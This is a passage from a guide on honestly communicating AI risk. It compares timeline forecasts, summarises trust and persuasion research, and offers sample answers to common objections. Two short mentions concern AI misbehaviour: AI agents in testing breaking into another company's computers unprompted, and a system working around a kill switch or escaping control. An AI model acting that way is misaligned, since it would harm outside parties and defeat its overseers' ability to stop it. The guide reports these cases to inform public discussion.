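If AI that powerful appeared next year, Ann's estimate would rise only to 12.5%, while Bashir's would rise to 50%. The numbers are invented, but real people who both say "10%" could differ just as much.

Even the abilities of today's AI systems are uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests these systems, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities are getting harder to measure.

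A forecast of when something will happen also needs to specify the event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi distinguishes the date when AI reaches a certain ability from the dates when it changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the course of events, and when everyone is dead. Speakers who don't separate these dates can mislead people without saying anything false. An OpenAI employee quoted in the newsletter noted that some people say humanity will no longer be "in control" when they mean extinction, while others mean something much milder.

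One way to keep the questions apart is to assume an answer to one and then ask about the next. For example, in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a small pilot survey, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) predicted how society would change if AI reached various hypothetical levels of ability.

### Numbers hold trust better than hedges

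Many scientists fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Britain. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read, instead of the range, that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

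On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. Only the hedge made a statistically significant difference. The table combines this experiment with three later ones, totaling 4,249 people. It shows effects in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no mention of uncertainty.

| | Numerical range | Verbal hedge |
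|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. In another test, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. One of the experiments used migration figures, and people who disliked immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way as people who didn't.

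The hedge may have done worse because it was vague, not just because it used words. The range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, while readers of "somewhat higher or lower" could imagine a much bigger error. By contrast, when van der Bles and colleagues added only "estimated" or "around", people didn't see the number as any less certain, so a speaker who says "AI could match human experts by around 2050" won't make the date sound less certain.

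Some loss of trust is also reasonable, because people should rely less on an uncertain number. Stating uncertainty never increased trust in these experiments, so speakers should do it because the uncertainty is real and not expect to gain trust from it.

These results may not hold for AI forecasts. Statisticians measured the unemployment rate by a known method, but nobody can measure when an invention will arrive, and a range of expert opinion may leave out the right answer. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with than uncertainty about facts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, wrote that a growing body of research had found no damage to credibility from stating uncertainty, but that it was unclear how far this applied in a pandemic. A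 speaker who gives a range for AI is making a sensible guess based on evidence about other subjects.

### 2050 or 2027?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. The median forecast for when it would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100, was 2050.

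People who quote only "2050" leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians, a rough method, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's estimate passes 50% only after that year. But the panel also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 under the same condition, or about 20% overall. A listener in her thirties might find this earlier date more important than the median.

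A median also hides how much panel members disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects advanced AI much sooner. It is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI rapidly improving itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means a system so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. thezvi also quotes them as giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will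 arrive before 2028. They call this "top-expert-dominating AI", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Forecasters | A panel of AI experts | The group's own authors |
| Milestone | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
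| Condition | The 2050 median assumes AGI arrives before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecast | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The definitions explain little of the gap. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires, if anything, more ability, though a company could reach it before selling anything. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. According to reader comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error about this kind of wording.

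The dates of the forecasts matter more, because the November update relied heavily on a new METR report. Lifland had previously expected the superhuman researcher in about 2030. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development) that METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

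There is evidence that the panel's forecasts are too slow. The panel expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all underestimated progress, while only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly.

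There is also evidence that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are too fast. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests made of tidy, easily marked tasks overstate AI's abilities. He says that in data from inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predicted. Performance on real work is better evidence than test results, but a few months of data from one company can't settle what will happen by 2028.

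An honest speaker could report the two forecasts like this:

Experts disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do nearly all desk work as well as skilled professionals. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it will happen by 2050. In November, a small group called the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The groups used somewhat different definitions, but that doesn't explain the gap. Neither was predicting whether people could control this AI or what harm it would do.

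Averaging the two dates would give roughly 2039, which neither group believes. The AI Futures Project expects the milestone to be long past by then, and the panel thinks it probably won't have arrived. Giving only one date can also mislead. Someone who saw only the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, would learn that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", but not that many others expect to wait decades. Quoting only 2050 would make the danger seem remote. People making plans need both dates, and thezvi, who puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, says that a plan has to work whether or not AI arrives that year.

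A speaker can use a detailed story to explain how something might happen, but not as evidence that it will. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted that every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. He thinks the detail is worthwhile because it gives people specific claims to examine.

Speakers should also keep their estimates separate from their wish to make people act. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. The new dates may be his sincere view, but listeners who know why he chose that language have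 a reason to discount them.

### Four ways to exaggerate

A speaker can get every date right and still present a lopsided picture. Morris (2026), in *VET*, offers a way to check for this, by asking how good or bad a message makes AI seem (valence), how well AI is supposed to work (effectiveness), and how fast AI and its effects are supposed to advance (trajectory). She uses these to describe four common stories in American media:

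| Story | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Morris thinks each story distorts something. Hype leaves out how slowly people adopt even technology that works, such as self-driving cars. Doom makes people overestimate unlikely events and trust AI too much, because it presents AI as almost all-powerful. Denial leaves out the many people who find AI useful. Normalcy, the view that AI will spread over decades as electricity did, sounds the most balanced, but she argues it could leave people unprepared.

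Morris's paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether her questions help anyone judge a message. A story's position in the table doesn't show that it is false, because AI might really be advancing fast. Morris calls the events in Doom stories "extremely low-probability", yet reports that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or even 50%. He may be wrong, but assuming that the probability is low doesn't show that Doom stories exaggerate it.

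AI can work badly and still be adopted too quickly, though Morris also sees a conflict between these two claims. A bad hiring program can do a lot of harm if thousands of employers buy it.

### When there is no consensus to report

Campaigners on other subjects often say that scientists agree instead of giving numbers. The idea behind this, called the gateway belief model, is that people who learn of a scientific consensus become more likely to accept its conclusion, and then to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about a consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI.

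That result does little to help someone warning about catastrophe. Supporting useful AI is different from believing that AI is dangerous, and the method depends on speakers being able to truthfully report a consensus. Experts have no consensus on the chance of catastrophe. Hinton has put it as high as 50%, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Some of them may also fear a catastrophe, but nobody could fairly say they agree that one is coming. A speaker who claimed such agreement would lose the argument as soon as a listener named one eminent scientist who disagrees.

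Experts agree on some narrower points. The median estimate among the institute's experts was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so at least half of them put the chance at 80% or higher. In 2023, many scientists and heads of AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that many informed people take the risk seriously, but not what share of experts do or how likely they think extinction is. According to Morris, some signatories may have meant only that the risk wasn't zero, while headlines suggested that they thought extinction might be near.

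### Earlier alarms

Many listeners have reason to be sceptical, because they have seen earlier warnings about new technology come to nothing. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how similar worries about young people and technology keep returning. A society becomes alarmed about a new technology, politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, the worry shifts to a newer one. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, though parents today might be glad if their children listened to the radio.

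Orben thinks technological determinism helps start these panics, because people who believe that technology changes society by itself expect it to affect everyone the same way. She cites a 1998 study in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. So telling people that AI is unstoppable may encourage the exaggerated fears that AI's promoters complain about.

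One false alarm was about comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for contributing to many children's "maladjustments". Legislators restricted comics in the hope of reducing aggression among the young, but it remained a problem. This doesn't prove that comics were harmless, but critics later attacked Wertham's methods, and little evidence remains that comics did harm.

In the 1920s, Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease, and other health experts correctly warned that adding lead to petrol would endanger the public. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway. Later research linked even low exposure to lead with lower intelligence in children, and governments eventually banned leaded petrol.

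**The alarm about the year 2000 is disputed.** Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent huge sums on repairs, and New Year's Day brought few serious problems. The repairs may have prevented them. Critics replied that countries that had done much less also escaped disaster, but those countries may have relied less on computers or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The fault was real, but there is no way to test how bad the day would have been without the repairs.

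Nobody can calculate from such cases how often alarms are false. Orben chose panics about children's media, and a historian of industrial chemicals would produce a very different list. No list could include a correct alarm about human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it. The history shows that widespread fear is weak evidence of danger, but it can't show that a particular argument is wrong. To do that, a sceptic has to find the step that fails.

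*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website from AI Forecast Ledger, had judged five famous predictions about AI by September 2026 and found that only one came true. The failures included Hinton's claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete. But the site collects "the loudest" predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest. Todd looked at a broader set of forecasters and found that most had been too cautious. Both findings are reasons not to trust a prediction because of who made it.

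Orben's work only partly supports sceptics who cite it to argue for waiting. She considers strict precaution extreme and worries that it ignores a technology's benefits. But like Langdon Winner, she thinks a technology gets harder to change once people depend on it, and they may come to depend on it before researchers have proved harm. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague have since argued that research on digital harms, including those of AI, is too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account.

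Forecasts about AI could end up as disputed as the year 2000 bug. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies do slow down and 2028 passes quietly, some people will say the warning worked and others that it was nonsense. A speaker can limit that argument by saying in advance what would count as a mistake: "If companies carry on at full speed and AI still can't do most office work by 2030, I was wrong about how fast this is moving." Even then, the speaker would not know whether people could control such AI once it arrived.

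## Choosing the speaker and answering objections

People judge a warning partly by who gives it, and many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who sell it. Suppose the head of an AI company says that its next model could help someone attack a power grid. A customer may take this as advertising, since a model that capable should also handle routine office work. A smaller rival may suspect that the company wants rules only a rich company can afford to follow. A regulator may give the statement extra weight as an admission against interest, meaning one that harms the person making it.

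### When the seller gives the warning

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, attracts investment and gives executives influence over regulation. A company can also call for strict rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones it sells now. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when they issued their warnings in September 2026, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the report that existential risk was again crowding out discussion of present dangers such as military AI.

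David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that he was still making the charge in August 2026. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a related argument about Europe, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' language about extinction and praised voluntary rules in September 2023, then pushed to weaken the EU's AI law a few months later. The order of events doesn't show that the warnings changed her mind, since she could have had other reasons to want a weaker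 law.

The companies have replied. In an August 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, and that warnings by AI leaders weren't the main reason for it. He doubted that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would win people back. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson cited its pause in training. Amodei had earlier denied that Anthropic engaged in "safety theater", but admitted to "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", according to Fortune (2025).

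Anthropic's years of asking for regulation show that it is consistent, but a company could consistently want rules that suit it. A pause is better evidence because it costs the company money. Listeners can test any company's warning by asking what the company gave up. OpenAI lost sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while an essay that ends by asking for trust costs almost nothing. Even a costly decision doesn't prove a noble motive, since a company might shelve a product to avoid lawsuits.

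### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argues that critics can spread hype without meaning to, which he calls "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines the term as criticism that both depends on and feeds the hype about a technology. The critic accepts a company's claim about how powerful its product is and disagrees only about whether that is good news. When introducing a podcast with Vinsel, Vice admitted that its own technology writers were often fond of criti-hype.

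*To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly detects people's feelings. Early drafts of the EU's AI law focused on mass emotional manipulation, which assumes the software works. Campaigners then shifted attention to harms people were actually suffering. For instance, an employer who screens applicants with such software can reject good ones because it works badly.

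A speaker can apply Vinsel's argument to a warning by asking whether anyone has seen the ability it describes or whether a company has only promised it. A warning about AI agents breaking into another company's computers passes because they have already done so, while a warning that AI will soon run the economy doesn't. But warnings about the future can't be limited to what has already happened, and a warning that helps a company's share price may still be true. If the ability doesn't exist yet, the speaker should say so and give reasons for expecting it that don't depend on the company's word.

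### Whom people say they trust

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found support for regulating AI but often only low to middling trust in companies or governments to manage it well. The 2023 figures in the table come from a summary of that research, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 result comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Bryson Gillette analysed in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from Quinnipiac's September poll.

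| Survey | Asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US voters, 2023 | Technology executives | 82% said they can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves |
| UK adults, 2023 | Technology companies | 18% were confident that they would develop AI responsibly |
| UK adults, 2023 | The government | 68% had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively |
| US and UK, 2023 | Government regulators | 63% and 66% said they don't understand new technology well enough |
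| US adults, 2025 | Guidance on AI safety | University AI researchers were among the most trusted; one in five trusted nobody |
| US adults, 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or no trust in them |

The questions differ too much to show a trend. The early figures fit Amodei's claim that distrust is older than the warnings of 2026. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed a public statement about extinction in May 2023, so earlier warnings may have contributed to the distrust.

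The poll also shows that no single kind of speaker suits everyone. Bryson Gillette found that people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. Among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody on AI safety, so sending a professor won't solve the problem for them.

### Does the speaker change what people believe?

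People may say they trust scientists and still respond much the same way to someone else. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI helps the environment, and another read that AI harms it. Within each group, half got the message from a scientist and half from a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

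| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The numbers are differences from the control group's average of 8.5. The content made a large difference and the messenger hardly any. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger clearly affected only one, people's preference for a fridge with AI in it.

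A speaker's identity may still matter. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on science, and neither messenger was selling anything. A chief executive might have done much worse. Both versions were also about energy use and emissions, and people may trust a stranger more readily on those subjects than on the possibility of extinction.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a preregistered experiment on subjects closer to this report's. They varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, automation and language models, and measured support for regulation. Their published summary gives no results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes giving AI experts one of four texts, including one by the eminent researcher Stuart Russell.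 Each author made a different argument, so the design can't separate the effect of Russell's reputation from that of his argument.

Weaker evidence suggests that names do matter. In the July dial tests by Engagious, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convinced liberals more than conservatives. Verasight (2026), a polling firm, found that 48% of Republicans supported a proposal on AI even when the question linked it to Senator Bernie Sanders, though his name may have reduced their support.

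On this evidence, an organiser should worry less about finding a famous scientist than about avoiding someone with an obvious stake. A speaker who does have a stake, including a campaigner, should say so in the first minute. ControlAI, a group that warns of extinction, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for all the videos on the group's own channel (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sponsorship buys reach, but viewers trust the presenter, so they need to know who paid.

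### What a conversation can change

Most research on changing minds in conversation is about subjects other than AI risk. The best-known technique is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks what someone thinks, listens without judging, and swaps personal stories before making any argument. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a version of it in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) and found that conversations of about ten minutes reduced South Florida voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

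In one experiment from their larger study, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), canvassers talked to voters about immigrants who were in the country illegally. Conversations that included a non-judgemental exchange of stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, while otherwise identical conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. The improvement is small and would move an average person above only about 53% of the comparison group, but few persuasion studies find any effect after so long.

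Exchanging personal stories may not work for AI risk. Nearly everyone can remember being treated as an outsider, and a canvasser can build on that memory, but nobody has a memory of losing control of a superintelligent machine. Stories about a daughter's chatbot or a brother's job would be easier to exchange, but they would lead to a conversation about those harms rather than about loss of control.

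Two-sided messages state the opposing case as well as the speaker's own. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 comparisons between two-sided and one-sided messages. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of about 0.08. Those that left the opposing arguments unanswered were slightly less persuasive, at about −0.05. Studies like these usually measure opinion straight after the message, so they give little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. When an objection has no good answer, admitting that may reduce agreement, but leaving the objection out would mislead people.

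The nearest evidence on AI comes from the Harvard event, where Soares faced counterarguments. Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their estimates of the risk. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares regard as further evidence that these people had really updated their beliefs. But confidence also rose among people whose estimates stayed the same. The rise in confidence is a mixed result because the question is unsettled, and a good discussion of it could reasonably leave people less sure. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read any message about AI and the environment rated themselves 4 to 5 points less informed on a 100-point scale than people who read none.

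People also listen more openly when they don't think anyone is trying to persuade them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Zakary Tormala, which found that people were more willing to hear opposing views from an AI system than from a person, partly because they thought the AI had no intent to persuade them. A speaker who wants to persuade can't honestly deny it, but can make it clear that listeners are free to disagree.

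### How to answer a sceptic

No one has tested the following procedure as a whole on AI. It combines the findings above with the requirement to be accurate.

1. **Ask which doubt they hold.** "What makes you say that?" is usually enough. Somebody who says "it's all nonsense" may doubt the technology, the danger or the speaker.
2. **Restate it fairly.** The test is whether they would agree with the summary. If they correct it, use their version.
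3. **Concede what is true.** Nearly every common objection contains something true, and a speaker who fights all of it will end up defending claims that are false.
4. **Make one claim and give the evidence for it.** Evidence can work even where experience doesn't. In a study of over 1,500 workers, some of whom had an AI "boss", factual information shifted opinions about using AI in government, while direct experience had little effect, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). With five claims, the listener can attack the weakest and ignore the rest.
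5. **Say what would change your mind.** It should be something that could actually happen. A speaker who can't think of anything should be less confident.
6. **Leave the judgement to them.** Don't ask whether they agree now. People seldom change their minds in front of an audience, and pressing them may provoke reactance.

### "It is only hype"

After asking, the speaker might learn that this person has used a chatbot at work and found it unreliable. A fair answer would be:

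> "You're right that companies oversell this, and the chatbot you used probably made things up. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. Unreliable software can still do that. If the next few generations of agents stayed within their instructions even when outsiders tested them hard, I'd be much less worried."

Expert opinion is relevant if the listener suspects that only companies talk about AI risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. The median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 78% of 111 experts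 agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The answer has limits, because academics who study AI also benefit when people think it is important, and a whole field can be wrong about its own future. The break-in also doesn't show that later systems could kill everyone, so a listener can understand and accept the evidence and still think extinction is far-fetched.

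### "You profit from saying this"

This is a question about the speaker, so the answer should begin there and not with a defence of Sam Altman.

> "I work for a charity that campaigns on AI, and we'd raise less money if people stopped worrying about it. So you shouldn't take my word for how big the danger is. But you can check that the law here doesn't make a company get an independent safety test before it releases a powerful model. If you find that it does, tell me and I'll stop saying it doesn't."

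When listeners have to take a claim on trust, the speaker's motive is a good reason to discount it, but motive is a poor reason to reject a claim they can check for themselves. A speaker who earns nothing from the subject can say so, but should also mention other interests, such as a book or a reputation for having been right.

If the objection is really about AI companies, Alexander has a fairly strong reply: many of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar point about Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of using the danger to increase sales. These histories make it unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell products, but people with sincere fears could still now favour rules that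 suit their companies. Alexander goes too far in calling all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", because a warning can be both sincere and profitable.

Some of the most demanding measures proposed by people who warn about AI would also badly hurt AI companies, so a company hoping for protection from small rivals would be unlikely to ask for them. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that regulation wasn't enough and called for an indefinite international moratorium on the most advanced AI.

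### "China will build it anyway"

In Engagious' groups, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. So people who raise this objection may be willing to support limits that also bind China, and a speaker who treats the objection as hostility could lose a potential ally.

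> "An American law doesn't bind China, and if we slowed down a lot on our own, we might lose our lead. I can't promise China would agree to limits. But a company can test its model for dangerous behaviour and report accidents whatever China does, because an AI system that gets out of control here is our problem first. For a bigger slowdown, I'd want an agreement that both sides can check. If nobody could check one, I'd stop asking for it."

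The speaker concedes a lot here because the competition argument is strong wherever a rival is already building. The reply also works better for some requests than others. Even a modest law slows a company a little if the company must wait weeks or months for test results, and the listener may reasonably ask how much delay is too much. *The AI safety debate* leaves open whether a slowdown without China is credible, and the speaker should too.

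International regulation of AI has some public support to build on. Dreksler and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of American voters who heard arguments for both international and national regulation, 41% preferred international and 24% preferred national. These results don't indicate what the Chinese government would accept.

### "Nothing I do matters"

This objection can mean that one person's effort makes no difference, or that no number of people could make one. The speaker should ask which the person means. Someone with the second belief might be thinking of a president who calls talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", or might ask, like one woman in Engagious' groups, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

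> "Your letter on its own almost certainly won't change the law. But I think our state representative hears very little about AI from people who live here, so thirty letters might get us a meeting, and she has a vote on this bill. If we get the meeting and nothing comes of it, we should try something else."

Before using this answer, the speaker would have to find out whether the bill exists, whether the legislator really hears so little from constituents, and whether she has said how she will vote. The answer also depends on thirty people writing, which nobody can promise. A listener with two jobs and a sick parent may decide that the slim chance isn't worth an evening, and the speaker has no evidence to prove her wrong. It would be dishonest to make her feel responsible for the outcome.

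### Rewriting a graduation speech

This invented passage resembles the speeches that graduates booed in May 2026. The imaginary speaker runs a software company.

> "Artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution. It is coming for every profession, including yours, whether you like it or not. You can be afraid of it or adapt, and the people who adapt will thrive."

A better version could go like this:

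> "My company sells AI software, which may bias me. You were right to notice that some employers, including me, now use AI for work we used to give new graduates. Forecasts of when AI could do nearly all desk work range from before 2028 to after 2050, and some of the people building it fear that it could escape human control. Companies decide what to release, managers decide whom to hire, and legislators can set rules for both. Some of you will want to use these tools, and some will want to slow them down. If you're offered a job, you can ask what AI does there, who decided that, and whether new staff get a say."

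| Change | Finding behind it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker admits an interest | 74% of Americans have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders | Shows the problem; nobody has shown that admitting an interest solves it |
| "Whether you like it or not" goes | Laurin and colleagues found that people valued a freedom more when its loss seemed likely but not certain | The studies were about driving laws |
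| Employers, managers and legislators replace "it is coming" | FrameWorks found that people who read about humans' part in AI were slightly less likely to think AI doesn't need them | A drop of about 4% to 6% |
| "You were right to notice" replaces "you can be afraid" | Graduates who gave reasons mostly talked about work, and none denied that it was changing | Reporters quoted only a handful |
| A range of dates replaces certainty | Van der Bles and colleagues found that numerical ranges cost little trust | They tested statistics, not forecasts |
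| Slowing AI down becomes a respectable choice | In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down | Shows opinion, not how graduates would react |
| A question to ask replaces "adapt" | Fear appeals worked about twice as well with a statement about efficacy | Mostly research on health |

The new passage is longer and less quotable, and students who came to boo might boo anyway. It also has to be true, so an executive whose company still hires as many graduates as before should drop the second sentence, however sympathetic it sounds.

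### Where honest persuasion ends

A speaker may choose which true things to say first, use a story, and pick words that listeners will understand. These are ways to persuade people without deceiving them. But a persuasive technique can also work for a false claim, so its success doesn't justify using it.

Hiding uncertainty is deceptive. Someone who believes that experts are deeply divided about extinction can't honestly tell a meeting that "the science is clear", even if that would persuade the meeting to vote for a good law. Leaving out a strong objection because the speaker has no answer to it is also deceptive, though harder to notice. A short talk has to leave things out, but it shouldn't omit a fact if a listener who learned it later would feel tricked.

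It is also dishonest to campaign on a risk one doesn't believe in. Environmental harm moved people most in the British trial by Social Change Lab, so a campaigner who cares only about extinction might be tempted to talk about data centres' use of water. If she thinks this is a serious problem, she can lead with it and say that other dangers worry her more. If she privately thinks it trivial, she is using her listeners' concern for a purpose they haven't agreed to, and they will have good reason to doubt her other claims.

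Speakers are tempted to promise control at the end of a talk, when people want to hear that there is a solution. The "kill switch" that Engagious tested is an example. A speaker can argue that companies should have to be able to shut their systems down in a crisis. But a switch at the company's data centre wouldn't affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded, and no one has shown that it would stop a system capable of working around it. The speaker can call it a sensible precaution but shouldn't tell a frightened audience that it will keep them safe.

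## Testing a message before using it

Nobody has tried the rewritten graduation speech on an audience. Speakers who want to know whether a new version works better than the old one have to test both, preferably on people who don't already agree with the speaker.

Suppose a campaigner wants the public to support a pause on the most powerful AI systems until independent testers have checked them. Her draft says that AI is coming whatever anyone wants, and that a pause would give people time to prepare. A colleague prefers a version that says companies and legislators decide what happens next. They can run an experiment to find out which is better.

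### The procedure

1. State the aim, which could be understanding, concern, policy support or action. The best message for one aim may do little for another. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tried 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Stressing social relevance did most to make people share articles and petitions, while getting them to think about the future did most for actions such as driving less or volunteering. The campaigner wants policy support, so she should judge her drafts by that.

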